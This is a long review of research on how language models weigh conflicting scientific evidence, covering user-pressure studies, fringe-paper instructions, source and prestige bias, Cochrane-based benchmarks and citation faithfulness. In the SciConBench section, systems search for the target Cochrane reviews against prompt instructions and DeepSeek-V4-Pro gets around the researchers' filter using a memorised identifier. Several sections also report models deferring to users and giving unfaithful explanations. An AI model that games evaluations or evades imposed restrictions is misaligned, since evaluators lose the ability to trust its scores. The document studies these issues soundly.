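The first two constraints together imply that A and C match, but the third requires them to differ, so an answer can satisfy at most two of the three. Six of the eight possible answers satisfy two, and the remaining two answers satisfy none.

The researchers can then make one answer look biologically right without changing the logic. Suppose A and B both treated cells with poly(I:C), a synthetic imitation of viral RNA that normally increases the activity of a gene called CXCL10. A biologist would suspect that both records are reversed if both laboratories report a fall, and that neither is if both report a rise. The laboratories agree in either case, so the constraint stays the same.

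The full task has 12 laboratories and 24 constraints. Of these constraints, 22 come from shared experiments, and the other two specify whether each of two records is reversed. One answer satisfies 23 constraints, a rival satisfies 22, and no other answer satisfies more than 21. The models received either the constraints themselves or 44 short laboratory reports that didn't identify which experiments were the same. The rival fitted expected biology much better than the best answer in one version of the reports, and about equally well in the neutral version.

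The table shows how many times out of 48 each model gave the best-supported answer and the rival.

| What the model received | GPT-5.6 Sol: best | GPT-5.6 Sol: rival | Claude Opus 5: best | Claude Opus 5: rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constraints stated directly | 43 | 3 | 46 | 1 |
| Reports, biology favours the rival | 31 | 15 | 13 | 34 |
| Reports, biology neutral | 37 | 9 | 38 | 1 |
| Reports favouring the rival, with a request to formalise them | 42 | 5 | 21 | 27 |
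| The same, plus a sentence stating that two laboratories ran each experiment | 41 | 4 | 44 | 4 |

Claude Opus 5 could solve the logical problem almost every time, but usually chose the rival when biology favoured it. The constraints were identical in the neutral version, so the biological content must have caused most of this difference. GPT-5.6 Sol's smaller change, from 31 to 37, could be due to chance.

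In the last two rows, one sentence about the design of the experiments raised Claude's score from 21 to 44, although the sentence did not identify the pairs or give the answer. This suggests that Claude went wrong by not recognising that the reports came in pairs, because it could reject the expected answer once it knew this. Someone reading supplement trials also has to work out first which ones are comparable, because two trials with opposite results conflict only if they tested similar doses on similar patients.

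Expected biology influenced GPT-5.6 Terra as well as Claude models. Claude Sonnet 5 never found the best-supported answer when biology favoured the rival, although it solved 44 of the 48 problems when the constraints were stated directly. GPT-5.6 Terra found the best-supported answer 13 times when biology favoured the rival and 29 times in the neutral version. Its results are harder to interpret because it was weaker at the underlying logic, solving 35 problems when the constraints were stated directly.

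The rival was strictly the wrong answer, because it breaks two constraints and the prompt allowed for only one faulty comparison. But choosing it was not necessarily bad science, since a biologist might discard a second comparison rather than conclude that many familiar effects were reversed. Zeevi and colleagues accept this and don't treat following the constraints as more scientific. The expectations came from GPT-5.6 Sol, which helped write the experiments, and nobody independently validated those expectations.

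Other experiments have found that models hold on to earlier beliefs. *DERELAB* (2026) tested whether models revise a conclusion when new information contradicts it, and found a significant bias towards the old conclusion in 17 of 19 combinations of model and reasoning task. Switching on extended reasoning suppressed the bias in one Qwen model. *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?* (2026) found that models given balanced evidence stayed closer to their prior belief if the documents supporting it came first.

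### Users who dispute the evidence

*Evaluating Evidence Grounding Under User Pressure in Instruction-Tuned Language Models* (Koneru, Joe and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when a user's opinion contradicts the evidence in the prompt. The study used 770 claims from two US National Climate Assessments, which rate confidence in each claim as very high, high, medium or low. Nineteen open-weight models had to give the same rating.

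The prompt contained the claim alone or added, in turn, a description of the evidence, a section on research gaps, and the authors' account of their confidence. In some versions, the user also pushed the model towards a wrong rating by stating a belief, questioning the right rating, or citing what other researchers had said. The table shows the percentage of ratings that three of the models got right, first without pressure and then when the user cited researchers.

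| Model | Claim, no pressure | Claim, pressure | Evidence added | Gaps added | Confidence account added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 52.9 | 4.3 | 38.1 | 35.8 | 58.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 50.5 | 7.4 | 26.6 | 29.2 | 56.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 31.8 | 28.3 | 24.0 | 19.4 | 49.6 |

Evidence in the prompt helped Mistral and Qwen resist a doubtful user. Llama and Gemma-3-12B gave way more often as evidence and then research gaps were added, and Gemma's score fell from 26.9% to 11.7%. Listing uncertainties may therefore make some models easier to sway. All the models in the table improved when the prompt included the authors' account of their own confidence, but that text describes the rating the models were supposed to give, and they still missed it more than 40% of the time.

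A model that always answered "high" would be 54% accurate, because the authors rated 54% of the claims "high". The smallest Gemma model scored 54.2% both with and without pressure, probably because it gave nearly the same answer every time, so its steady score is little guide to how it uses evidence.

The pressure was also unusually blunt. Each message ended with "Please rate it accordingly", and the model could reply only with a letter, so it could not do as the user asked and also point out that the evidence contradicted the user's view. In some of these failures, the model may have been following an instruction rather than accepting that view.

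*Robust for the Wrong Reasons* (Cheon, 2026) found no such retreat in the same three families of small model. Users asked about climate change, vaccine safety and evolution in a neutral, concerned or sceptical way, and the models answered in ordinary prose. When users were strongly sceptical about climate change, Llama used nearly three times as many phrases asserting the scientific consensus. Qwen used somewhat more, and Mistral hardly changed. None of the three shifted towards presenting the consensus and its critics as equals.

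Counting phrases is a crude measure, because a user who questions the consensus invites a reply about the consensus. But when another model compared pairs of Llama's answers, it rated the answer to the sceptic as more assertive in 63.6% of pairs, so the change probably wasn't only in vocabulary.

The result was less reassuring for vaccines, where Llama rebutted myths slightly less firmly when the user was sceptical. Longer conversations also changed the results. Over five turns of increasing scepticism about climate change, Llama asserted established facts less strongly but corrected myths more strongly, and Qwen's answers weakened overall. Cheon tested only a modest number of items this way.

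The two studies therefore disagree about whether these models defer to users on science. Differences between the tasks probably explain much of the disagreement. In Koneru and colleagues' test, the user names a rating and tells the model to give it, whereas in Cheon's the user expresses doubt and leaves the model free to argue. It is also easier to defend the fact that humans are warming the climate than a rating of "high" rather than "medium" for a particular regional impact. The supplement question is phrased more like Cheon's test, since the woman only hints at the answer she wants, but its evidence is open to judgement, as in Koneru and colleagues' test.

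The results for Mistral conflict more directly with Cheon's explanation. A probe perfectly separated neutral from sceptical prompts in the activations of Llama and Qwen, but was only 72% accurate for Mistral. Cheon concludes that Mistral resists the user's scepticism because it largely fails to represent it. Yet Mistral's accuracy in the climate ratings fell from 52.9% to 4.3% when the user cited researchers, so it can respond to disagreement when the user puts it forcefully. The probe may have missed information that the network uses. Neither study tested a leading commercial model.

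### Ten fringe papers and an instruction

In *Large language models eroding science understanding*, Collins, Grote and colleagues (2026) set up two custom versions of ChatGPT, both running GPT-5.1, and gave each one ten papers from viXra, an online repository for alternative science. One set of papers was about gravitational waves and the other was about the fine structure constant, a number that governs the strength of electromagnetism and that physicists can measure but not derive. The researchers instructed the models to treat the papers as authoritative, to avoid comparing them with mainstream work and not to give references leading back to viXra.

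Two physicists on the team marked the answers out of ten. On gravitational waves, ordinary ChatGPT scored from 6 to 10 and the altered version from 0 to 2. The pattern was similar for the fine structure constant, where the altered version claimed, for example, that the constant could be derived from the best way to pack spheres, which the physicists consider a numerical coincidence.

The markers had selected the papers and presumably knew which system had written each answer, but the differences were so large that this hardly matters. The test shows less than its title suggests. The model's instructions forbade it to weigh fringe papers against mainstream ones, so its answers don't reflect a preference for the fringe. Collins and colleagues call the work a demonstration, and it does show how little effort the change took. Choosing the papers took about ten hours per topic, and nobody had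 to retrain the model. A new user would not see the instructions or know that anyone had chosen the papers.

The laboratory task suggests almost the opposite, since Claude's answers there often followed its expectations rather than the record. The obvious difference is that GPT-5.1 had been told which documents to believe, though it had good reason to expect the mainstream answer. A reader of a confident summary can't tell which of these influences prevailed.

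### What makes a document persuasive

Most users don't tell models which sources to believe. In *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024) studied how models choose between web pages without such instructions. They collected pages that gave opposite answers to questions such as whether the sweetener aspartame is linked to cancer. A model read one paragraph for "yes" and one for "no" and had to pick an answer. A paragraph's win rate was the share of its pairings in which the model picked that paragraph's answer.

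The researchers then edited the paragraphs. Compared with adding the words "Thanks for reading!", adding scientific references or making the tone more objective left the win rate unchanged or lowered it. Adding a line stating which question the text was about raised it considerably. The models' choices depended on whether a text looked relevant and little on the signs of quality that people use.

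These were models from 2023, including GPT-4 and Llama 2, and the text did not show where each page came from. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, added the sources. They took fictional people, companies and buildings from an existing dataset, so that training could not have taught a model the answer, and altered one detail at a time. They then gave 13 open-weight models two tables that disagreed on that detail, each under the name of an invented source. For each pair they calculated

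P(answer A, with sources named) − P(answer A, without sources)

If naming a government agency as the source of A raises A's probability from 0.50 to 0.70, the effect of naming the agency is 0.20. Models generally favoured government sources most, then newspapers, then individuals and social media users.

Repetition could reverse this order. When a table from one social media user appeared twice, all 13 models preferred it to a single table from a government agency. When the user table appeared only once but was attributed to two different users, the models still preferred the government table, so repeating the text had more effect than adding a second source. *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?* similarly found that paraphrases of one document were often about as persuasive as separate documents. Models could therefore give a small supplement trial too much weight if a press release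 and several news stories repeated its result.

A model that reads research also sees journal names and citation counts. In *Authority Bias in Conversational Search Engines for Academic Paper Recommendation*, Jinadu, Ghazvinian and colleagues (2026) asked eight models to recommend one of ten computer science papers for a question. They then swapped the authors, affiliations, citation counts and places of publication between prestigious and obscure papers, leaving the titles and abstracts unchanged. The recommendation changed 39.2% of the time.

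Jinadu and colleagues attribute all of these changes to prestige, which is too strong. They used the models' default settings, which usually involve some randomness, so the figure includes any changes that would occur between identical runs. The share of recommendations that went to the most prestigious papers is better evidence that prestige matters. It fell from 52.1% with their real details to 32.5% after the swap, and random variation would not consistently lower it.

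In a pilot with three small models, where a paper was published had the strongest influence and the authors' institutions had almost none. So the earlier example of a model that secretly favours famous universities may involve the wrong kind of prestige, at least for computer science.

### Comparing the stated reason with the known cause

Jinadu and colleagues came closest to checking explanations against a known cause. They had models justify each recommendation and used software to search the justifications for references to prestige. With a neutral prompt, 31.6% of justifications contained one. When the prompt told models to ignore all prestige and judge only the abstract, this fell to 7.6%, but swapping the prestige details still changed 31.4% of recommendations, compared with 44.2% under the neutral prompt. Someone who read only the justifications would have thought that the instruction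 had almost eliminated the influence of prestige.

Random variation could account for part of this gap too. Suppose 25% of recommendations would change between identical runs, close to the rate at which Yun and colleagues' models contradicted themselves on a repeated medical question. After a rough subtraction of this variation, the changes due to prestige would fall from about 19% to 6%, a drop of two-thirds, while mentions of prestige fell by three-quarters. The explanations would still omit prestige in many cases, but the instruction would have reduced its effect on recommendations nearly as much as it reduced mentions of it. The totals also don't show whether the justifications that omitted prestige were for the recommendations it had changed.

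Two studies compared models' general descriptions of themselves with their behaviour. Wan and colleagues asked models to rate how convincing each paragraph was, and the ratings had little relation to which paragraphs the models sided with. Schuster and colleagues asked which of two sources was more credible, without giving any conflicting facts. The answers agreed with the model's behaviour in 139 of 195 comparisons and contradicted it in 38. Models can therefore describe some of their preferences correctly, but neither team asked them to explain a particular verdict.

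*Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?* compared models' beliefs before and after they wrote out their reasoning and found that the beliefs barely changed. The paper suggests that the reasoning often rationalises a belief the model had already formed from the documents. But a model that had weighed the documents properly at first reading would also have no need to change its mind, and its written reasons could be accurate.

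Collins and colleagues marked the physics in the answers but did not check the grounds the answers gave, which readers can do from the published transcripts. The first answer about the fine structure constant begins by claiming that "across the literature" physicists consistently trace it to a deeper law, then names authors and years. That literature was ten papers that the researchers had picked and the model had instructions to believe. The stated grounds are false, but only someone who knew about the set-up could be sure of that.

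The experiments with disputing users and with laboratory reports did not test whether the models' stated reasons were faithful. Koneru and colleagues accepted only letters as answers. Cheon compared the models' prose with their activations, which shows something about how they process scepticism but not whether they explain its effect faithfully. Zeevi and colleagues recorded only final answers, although their task would suit such a test well. If Claude chose the rival and explained that the other answer required too many biological surprises, that would match the known cause, whereas a claim that the rival satisfied the most comparisons would be false.

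*Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) offers a way to make such checks more precise. It gives a model mixed findings one at a time and records the probability p that the model assigns to a hypothesis, such as that a drug reduces the activity of a certain gene. The weight of finding number k is

w(k) = logit p(k) − logit p(k − 1), where logit p = log(p / (1 − p))

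Suppose a model gives the claim that the supplement works a probability of 0.50, raises it to 0.80 after a small positive trial, and lowers it to 0.60 after a large negative one. The findings' weights, measured as changes in logit, are about +1.39 and −0.98. Using the logit scale lets us compare a finding's weight between a model that starts out doubtful and one that starts out convinced. For example, a weight of +1.39 would also move a model from 0.10 to 0.31.

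If this model then explained that it had relied mainly on the large trial, its explanation would be inconsistent with the numbers. One sequence would not be enough to prove the explanation false, since the order of the evidence can affect how much each piece counts. The researchers would have to present the trials in many orders and average the weights. They would also need a model that reports its probabilities consistently and an explanation specific enough to test, because one such as "The evidence is mixed, but on balance favourable" is compatible with any set of weights.

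## Comparisons with conclusions written by experts

Researchers who write the conflicting evidence themselves know which answer it supports, but nobody knows this for a real dispute such as the one over the joint-pain supplement. The closest substitute for a known answer is the conclusion that specialists reached after reading the same trials. Researchers can ask a model the specialists' question, compare the two conclusions and count the differences.

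Most of these comparisons use Cochrane reviews. A Cochrane team searches for every relevant study, judges how reliable each one is, combines the results and writes a paragraph of conclusions. A systematic review takes 67 weeks on average, so a model that could produce one of the same quality in minutes would be very useful.

These comparisons assume that the experts' conclusions are the right standard. This is reasonable when reviewers have pooled a dozen large trials that agree, because a model that contradicts them is probably wrong. The assumption is weakest for disputed questions, where the evidence is thin and conflicting. A second competent team might have reached a different conclusion, so a mismatch shows only that the model differs from the first team.

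### Giving models the reviewers' own studies

Polzak, Lozano and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Match the Conclusions of Systematic Reviews?*, removed the search from the task. Their test, MedEvidence, has 284 questions from 100 Cochrane reviews. Each question asks whether an outcome is higher, lower or the same with one treatment than with another. The model receives the studies behind the reviewers' answer, as full text where that is freely available and otherwise as abstracts. It then chooses one of five answers:

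- higher
- lower
- no difference
- uncertain effect, if the reviewers analysed the data but could not reach a definite conclusion
- insufficient data, if no study had enough data to analyse

Three annotators wrote the questions. They kept a question only if studies carrying at least 75% of the weight in the reviewers' analysis reported usable numbers, so the models had most, but not always all, of the reviewers' information.

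DeepSeek V3 scored highest of the 25 models, with 62.4%, followed by GPT-4.1 with 60.4%. The best clinician, working under a time limit, beat every model but agreed with the reviewers on less than 75% of the questions, so the clinician's score is a fairer target for the models than 100%.

One question was whether people whose hearts have stopped are more likely to survive if a bystander gives continuous chest compressions than if the bystander pauses to give rescue breaths. None of the three trials found a significant difference, and a model answered "no difference". But when the reviewers pooled the trials, they found that survival was 1.21 times as high with continuous compressions (95% confidence interval 1.01 to 1.46). The model had treated three inconclusive results as evidence of no effect, which shows that counting trials can hide a benefit as well as exaggerate one.

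Another question was whether starting HIV treatment early raises the risk of a dangerous inflammatory reaction in people who also have a fungal infection. This reaction can occur when treatment revives the immune system. One study found a significantly higher risk and the other found no significant difference. A model answered "higher", but the reviewers called the effect uncertain because there had been very few cases, the diagnosis was subjective, and the people making it knew which treatment each patient had received.

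This second error was typical. The models did best when the right answer was "higher" or "lower" and worst when it was "uncertain effect". They were also more accurate when the reviewers had rated the evidence as more certain under GRADE. Polzak and colleagues tried a prompt that told models to describe each study's design and participants and to grade its evidence, but the pattern remained. They conclude that models lack scientific scepticism towards weak findings. The inflammatory reaction example fits this conclusion. However, weak evidence also leaves more room for competent readers to disagree, so human accuracy would probably fall too.

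They also report that DeepSeek V3 was right 92% of the time when every study agreed with the reviewers' answer and 41% when none did. This comparison is partly circular, because they decided whether a study agreed by asking DeepSeek V3 to answer the question from that study alone. If a question had only one study, they were giving the model nearly the same test twice. If it had several and none agreed, that could mean that the studies conflicted, that the answer emerged only when their results were pooled, or that DeepSeek V3 had misread them all. The measure is less circular for the other models, which showed the same trend.

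Accuracy improved little beyond about 70 billion parameters, and further training on medical text usually lowered it. Reasoning models did not consistently beat ordinary ones. Models normally had to write a rationale before answering, but removing this requirement did not significantly change accuracy. The rationales may still have changed individual answers without improving overall accuracy, as happened with Lanham and colleagues' logic questions.

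DeepSeek V3 and GPT-4.1 are now old models. Cochrane published the reviews between 2014 and April 2024, so the models' training data may have included some of them, which would have raised the models' scores.

### Finding the studies as well

Jung, Diniz and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?*, set a harder task, in which the model must find evidence on the web and write a paragraph. Their collection, SciConBench, began with 9,107 Cochrane reviews and had grown to 9,214 by October 2026. A language model turns each review's objectives into a question, and the review authors' conclusions serve as the reference answer. The main test used the 268 reviews published after January 2025, too late for any of the eight tested systems to have trained on them.

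A system with web access can look up the review. In a blog post, Jung reports finding in the logs that systems had searched for the Cochrane articles, against the instructions in the prompt. The researchers therefore built a filter between the model and the web, which they call a clean room. It removes search results that come from Cochrane's sites, have "Cochrane" or the review's title in their title, or appeared after the review. It also blocks any page that contains "Cochrane" or the review's title.

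In a check of 150 search results and pages, the filter caught every copy of the target reviews but missed a few indirect leaks, such as news coverage. DeepSeek-V4-Pro later got around the filter by requesting a review from a medical database using an identifier it had memorised, and the researchers then fixed this.

The filter probably also makes the task harder than the one the reviewers faced. Other systematic reviews often list Cochrane's databases in their methods as sources searched, so the filter will also block many of those reviews, which a human team would read.

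### Scoring a conclusion fact by fact

To score a paragraph, software splits it into atomic facts, which are statements that each contain a single piece of information. A judge model, GPT-5.4-mini, then compares the facts with the review. Suppose Cochrane reviewers had studied the nine supplement trials and a model's conclusion contained these five facts:

| Fact in the model's conclusion | Judged against the review |
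|---|---|
| Seven small trials found less pain | Supported |
| Two large trials found no effect | Supported |
| The results are inconsistent | Supported |
| On average, the supplement gives moderate relief | Contradicted |
| It works best in people under 50 | Not supported |

Precision measures how much of the model's conclusion is correct:

precision = share supported × (1 − share contradicted) = 3/5 × (1 − 1/5) = 0.48

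A contradicted fact thus costs more than one that the review doesn't mention. Recall runs in the other direction and measures how many of the reviewers' facts the model included. Suppose the reviewers' conclusion has four facts: the two large trials found no effect, the results are inconsistent, the supplement makes little or no difference to pain, and the certainty of the evidence is low. The model included the first two, so

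recall = 2/4 = 0.50

F1 combines the two scores as their harmonic mean, which is low if either of them is low:

F1 = 2 × 0.48 × 0.50 / (0.48 + 0.50) ≈ 0.49

The model in this example got most of the details right but the verdict wrong. Recall counts every fact equally, so a conclusion that had the right verdict but left out two details could score the same.

The labels are also uncertain. When two doctors labelled facts for precision, they agreed 69% of the time, and the judge model agreed with each of them about as often. For recall, the doctors agreed 83% of the time. The judge seems about as good as a single doctor, but the doctors often disagreed about whether a review supported a statement.

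### Scores with and without the review

The table shows the average F1 of five systems. The last two are research agents, which run many searches before they write, so the study did not test them without web access.

| System | No web access | Web access | Web access with the review blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 0.332 | 0.344 | 0.300 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.291 | 0.382 | 0.297 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.239 | 0.213 | 0.194 |
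| o4-mini-deep-research | – | 0.427 | 0.315 |
| o3-deep-research | – | 0.508 | 0.337 |

OpenAI's o3-deep-research had the best score in the clean room, 0.337, down from 0.508 when it could reach the review. Jung and colleagues conclude that much of the performance on the open web comes from finding the experts' answer. The size of the drop supports this conclusion, although the filter also blocked other useful pages.

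GPT-5.1 scored 0.332 without web access, almost as high as the best research agent in the clean room. Searching under the filter didn't improve its score and raised Claude's by less than 0.01. The models were presumably trained on reports of many of the underlying trials, and perhaps on earlier versions of the same reviews. A system may therefore write a decent paragraph about a treatment while drawing little on the papers it fetched and cited.

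An analysis of 20 logs suggests that the systems had more trouble using evidence than finding it. Eighteen logs contained a failure in synthesis, such as stating a "very uncertain" finding too confidently or inventing the size of an effect. Six contained errors in searching for or choosing sources.

A system can score 0.337 without two-thirds of what it wrote being false, because true facts also lower precision if they are absent from the text that the judge used. GPT-5.1's conclusions contained about 53 facts on average in the clean room, compared with between 10 and 11 in the reviewers', and many of the extra facts may have been true. When the researchers submitted the reviewers' own conclusions as a check, the F1 was 0.95. This shows that the scoring works when the text is identical, but not what a second team of experts would score if they wrote their own conclusion.

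The newest results, in the November 2026 version of the paper, show some progress. GPT-6.1 Sol reached 0.411 in the clean room, and no model exceeded 0.49 for precision, recall or F1. The project's website, SciConBench, tests the latest model from each of seven developers every month, on a fixed set of reviews and on newly published ones. The new reviews matter because each generation of models may have trained on the older reviews.

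### Consumer services

Jung and colleagues also put the 268 questions to three services that the public or doctors use, without blocking anything. OpenEvidence, a service for clinicians, had the highest F1, 0.522. Google's AI Overview, the summary that appears above search results, scored 0.384, and its AI Mode scored 0.361. At least one fact contradicted the Cochrane review in 50.8% of OpenEvidence's conclusions, 56.3% of AI Overview's and 59.0% of AI Mode's.

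These percentages sound worse than the F1 scores, partly because a single contradiction is enough for a conclusion to count. The judge's mistakes add up in the same way. If it wrongly marked 2% of facts as contradictions, a flawless conclusion with 30 facts would have a 45% chance of being counted. However, the contradictions can't all be the judge's mistakes, because the doctors agreed on a final verdict of "contradicted" for 19 of the 129 facts in the sample they labelled.

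The audit is still worrying because the services could have found the review and repeated its conclusions. A user would have done better to open the review itself, since such reviews usually have a plain-language summary.

### Claims broader than their source

A summary can also go wrong when the model has only one text to summarise and no conflict to resolve. Peters and Chin-Yee, in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the abstracts and articles they summarised. They counted a conclusion as generalised if it did at least one of three things:

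- It made a claim about a whole category without a quantity, such as "parental warmth is protective".
- It reported a result in the present tense, which extends it beyond the people in the study.
- It recommended an action.

One abstract reported that two doses of the diabetes drug dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes, with no effect on body mass index. A summary by LLaMA 3.3 70B called the drug an effective and safe treatment option for such patients. The summary leaves out the doses, the period and the comparison with a placebo, all of which a doctor might want to know.

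Of 100 abstracts from medical journals, 20 contained a generalised conclusion. The table shows how many of the 100 summaries contained one after a simple request and after a prompt that also told the model not to introduce inaccuracies.

| Model | Simple request | Request for accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89 | 93 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 80 |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 87 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 24 |

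Asking for accuracy made the summaries broader in three of these four models, and across the study it roughly doubled the odds of a generalised conclusion. This matters in practice because a user who asks for accuracy may assume that the request has worked. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest, but have not tested, a parallel with people who are told not to think of a pink elephant and then can't avoid it. Lowering the randomness of the output reduced the odds of a generalised conclusion by 76% compared with a typical setting.

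The full articles also had summaries that experts had written for doctors in *NEJM Journal Watch*. The odds of a generalised conclusion were 4.85 times as high in the models' summaries as in the experts'. An odds ratio is easy to misread as a ratio of probabilities. If 40% of the experts' summaries had generalised, for example, an odds ratio of 4.85 would mean that 76% of the models' summaries did, which is less than twice as many.

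However, an abstract's caution is a questionable baseline. The study did not assess whether the broader claims were justified, and some probably were, because a good trial supports conclusions about patients who weren't in it. The caution may also reflect a journal's style. Generalised conclusions appeared in 88 of the 100 abstracts from general science journals, but in only 20 of the 100 medical abstracts. Evidence in other fields is unlikely to generalise four times as often. Leading medical journals tend to prefer the past tense, and a summary that changes "was associated with" to "is associated with" counts as broader.

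This objection weakens the claim that the summaries mislead people about the world, but not the claim that they depart from their sources. Someone who asks for a summary wants to know what the paper reported, and the experts at *Journal Watch* stayed much closer to it. A better test would separate changes of tense from omissions of doses, time limits and patient groups, because those omissions can change how a doctor treats someone.

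The models' age is a bigger limitation. Peters and Chin-Yee tested their newest models in March 2025, and these are now several generations old. In their sample, newer models tended to generalise more than older ones, but the Claude models did not differ significantly from the abstracts, so the trend depended on the developer. SciConBench's later error analysis also found overly broad conclusions in newer systems, but it did not use the same three criteria, so the 2025 percentages may not apply to current models.

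### Where the guidelines disagree

On 20 October 2026, Ben-Gurion University announced a study in *Annals of Internal Medicine* that compared six commercial models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI with guidelines written by doctors, according to Báo Mới's *Trí tuệ nhân tạo*. The researchers wrote 225 short cases based on 15 recommendations from Choosing Wisely, a campaign against unnecessary medical procedures. For each recommendation, ten cases called for leaving out a test or treatment and five called for going ahead. For example, a young man whose back hurts after he moved furniture doesn't need a scan, but a woman who once had breast cancer and has new back pain at night may need one.

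Each model answered every case three times, which gave 4,050 answers. The models recommended a procedure in 5.4% of the cases that didn't call for one, and advised against it in 0.6% of the cases that did. The Jewish Chronicle's *AI chatbots can identify unnecessary medical tests* reports that, on the two worst topics, models recommended an unnecessary ultrasound for 42.8% of patients with a small thyroid nodule found by chance and an unnecessary electrocardiogram (a recording of the heart's electrical activity) for 28.3% of low-risk patients.

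Six models answered each topic's ten such cases three times, giving 180 answers per topic. The two rates therefore correspond to 77 and 51 answers, or 128 in all. Across all 15 topics, 5.4% of the 2,700 answers, or about 146, contained unnecessary recommendations, so nearly nine in ten of these came from these two topics. Eight topics had none.

The researchers link the thyroid errors to conflicting guidelines, because the American Thyroid Association and the American College of Radiology give different advice about imaging small nodules. The reason for the electrocardiogram errors is less clear. According to UA.News' *Israeli study finds AI advised unnecessary ultrasounds in 42.8% of responses*, models recommended electrocardiograms mostly when patients reported palpitations, which a doctor might reasonably want to check. So the finding that errors are concentrated where experts disagree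 rests mainly on one topic out of 15.

That topic also shows the limits of scoring models against expert guidelines. If two professional bodies disagree and the test treats one position as correct, the test marks a model wrong for taking the other, even though specialists hold it. The better answer would explain that the guidelines conflict, and why. Counting recommendations for or against a procedure can't show whether a model did this.

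The differences between models may matter more to users than the average. On the same disputed cases, one model recommended unnecessary tests less than 10% of the time and another 80%. But Dean Ariel, one of the researchers, told the Israeli news site Ynet that a model rarely changed its recommendation between runs. A patient who asked the same chatbot again would usually get the same answer, and might mistake this consistency for medical consensus. Asking another company's chatbot would be a better check.

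The cases were short, in English and written for the test, and each answer came from a single prompt. A second AI system graded the answers before doctors reviewed them. The study did not test what happens when an anxious patient insists on a scan.

Johnson and Gaissmaier (2026) found that models departed from the recommendations of the US Preventive Services Task Force, which advises on screening and other preventive care, mainly by avoiding definite statements. Newer models agreed with the task force much more often. In MedEvidence, by contrast, models tended to choose a definite answer when the reviewers were uncertain. One possible reason is that MedEvidence required one of five fixed answers, while a chatbot giving health advice can hedge freely.

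### Matching experts' confidence

Climate assessments allow a more direct comparison, because their authors rate their confidence in each claim. Koneru and colleagues' experiment used US assessments, whose ratings are similar to the IPCC's. The models often failed to match the assessment's rating, even when they were given only the claim and no user pushed them towards a wrong rating.

Those errors don't show that the models weigh climate evidence badly, because the models were given only the claims and no evidence to weigh. They could only recall the literature or guess from the wording. A fair test on the IPCC's ratings would have to supply the evidence without the rating, give partial credit for a neighbouring rating, and report how often independent experts agree with the published one.

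### Agreement without the reasoning

Reviews go out of date, which affects some tests more than others. MedEvidence gives the model the reviewers' own studies, so trials published later do not affect the comparison. In the audit of consumer services, the services could use newer trials, and the scoring could penalise them for being more current than the review. This was probably rare, because the reviews were recent and most Cochrane conclusions stay the same after an update.

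Matching the experts' conclusion also doesn't show how the model reached it. When all the studies in a review agree, a model can get the right answer by weighing them, counting them, or reading only one. MedEvidence asked models for their rationales but scored only the final answers. SciConBench checks every fact in a paragraph, including statements about the quality of the evidence, but a model can describe that quality correctly without having used it to reach its conclusion.

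Suppose a model reaches the same conclusion as the reviewers, that the supplement makes little or no difference, and explains that the two large trials deserve the most weight. It may have weighted them that way, repeated the review's conclusion from its training data, or leaned towards "no" because most supplements don't work. Its answer would get the same mark in each case. Researchers could test the explanation by swapping the results of the large and small trials and asking again. A model that gives large trials the most weight should now conclude that the supplement works, while one that relied on its training data or a general tendency to answer "no" would still conclude that it doesn't.

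## Whether citations and stated confidence show what produced a summary

A model that reaches the reviewers' conclusion may have derived it from the trials or reproduced it from the review in its training data. If a summary cites a large trial for the claim that the supplement does little for joint pain, readers will assume that the model based the claim on that trial. The citation therefore serves as an explanation of where the claim came from, and like any other explanation, it can be unfaithful.

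### Correct citations and faithful ones

Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, first set out this problem for systems that fetch documents. A citation is correct if the document supports the claim, and faithful if the document also had a causal effect on the claim. Suppose a model answers that the capital of Germany is Berlin and cites a document that supports this. The model may have taken the answer from the document, or it may have produced it from its training and cited the document because it matched, but the text is identical in both cases.

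Many citations are incorrect. *Cited but Not Verified* (2026) tested 14 models that write research reports. Their links nearly always worked and usually led to relevant pages, but those pages may not have supported the specific claims nearly half the time. Readers can find these errors by opening the page, but they can't detect a correct but unfaithful citation that way. Some papers, including *On-Device Deep Research at 4B* (2026), call a citation "faithful" if the source merely supports the claim.

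Whether a cited source produced an answer or only supports it matters little when the question is the capital of Germany. It matters in a scientific dispute because almost any conclusion has some source that supports it. Whether a model already leans towards saying that a supplement works or that it doesn't, it can correctly cite a trial that agrees.

### Attaching a source afterwards

Citations added after a draft is finished, as some of OpenScholar's are, can't show where a claim came from. Even when a model writes the citations along with the answer, the bracketed number usually comes after the claim, so the model can choose it by finding a passage that resembles what it has just written.

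van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, looked for this process inside Llama-3.1-8B, a small open-weight model. They asked questions such as "What is the capital of Uganda?" and supplied either a document with the answer or an irrelevant one. Then they copied activations from one run to the other and measured whether the model became more likely to write an opening bracket, which starts a citation, or a full stop.

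Copying the activations at the word "Uganda" in the question was enough to restore or disrupt citing, although the question was the same in both runs. Copying the activations at the answer had less effect. In a further test, amplifying the citation-promoting components by 20% restored over 90% of missing citations and barely changed answer accuracy. The model seems to cite a document partly because a name in it matches a name in the question. van Dort and Heuss conclude that this process can run alongside the one that produces the answer. But they didn't trace how the model produced the answer, so the two processes may overlap more than this suggests.

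### Planting words in the wrong document

Wallat and colleagues tested Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that Cohere had trained to answer from documents. The model answered questions from five retrieved passages. The researchers then took a short phrase that the model had supported with a citation, such as "Emperor penguin", added it to a passage that the model had not cited for that phrase, and asked again. The model cited the altered passage in 12% of cases when the passage was random, 57% when it was relevant but previously uncited, and 55% when the model had already cited it for something else.

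These figures show how easily a planted phrase leads a model to add a citation. They don't show the rate of unfaithfulness among ordinary citations, although the paper's abstract presents 57% as that rate.

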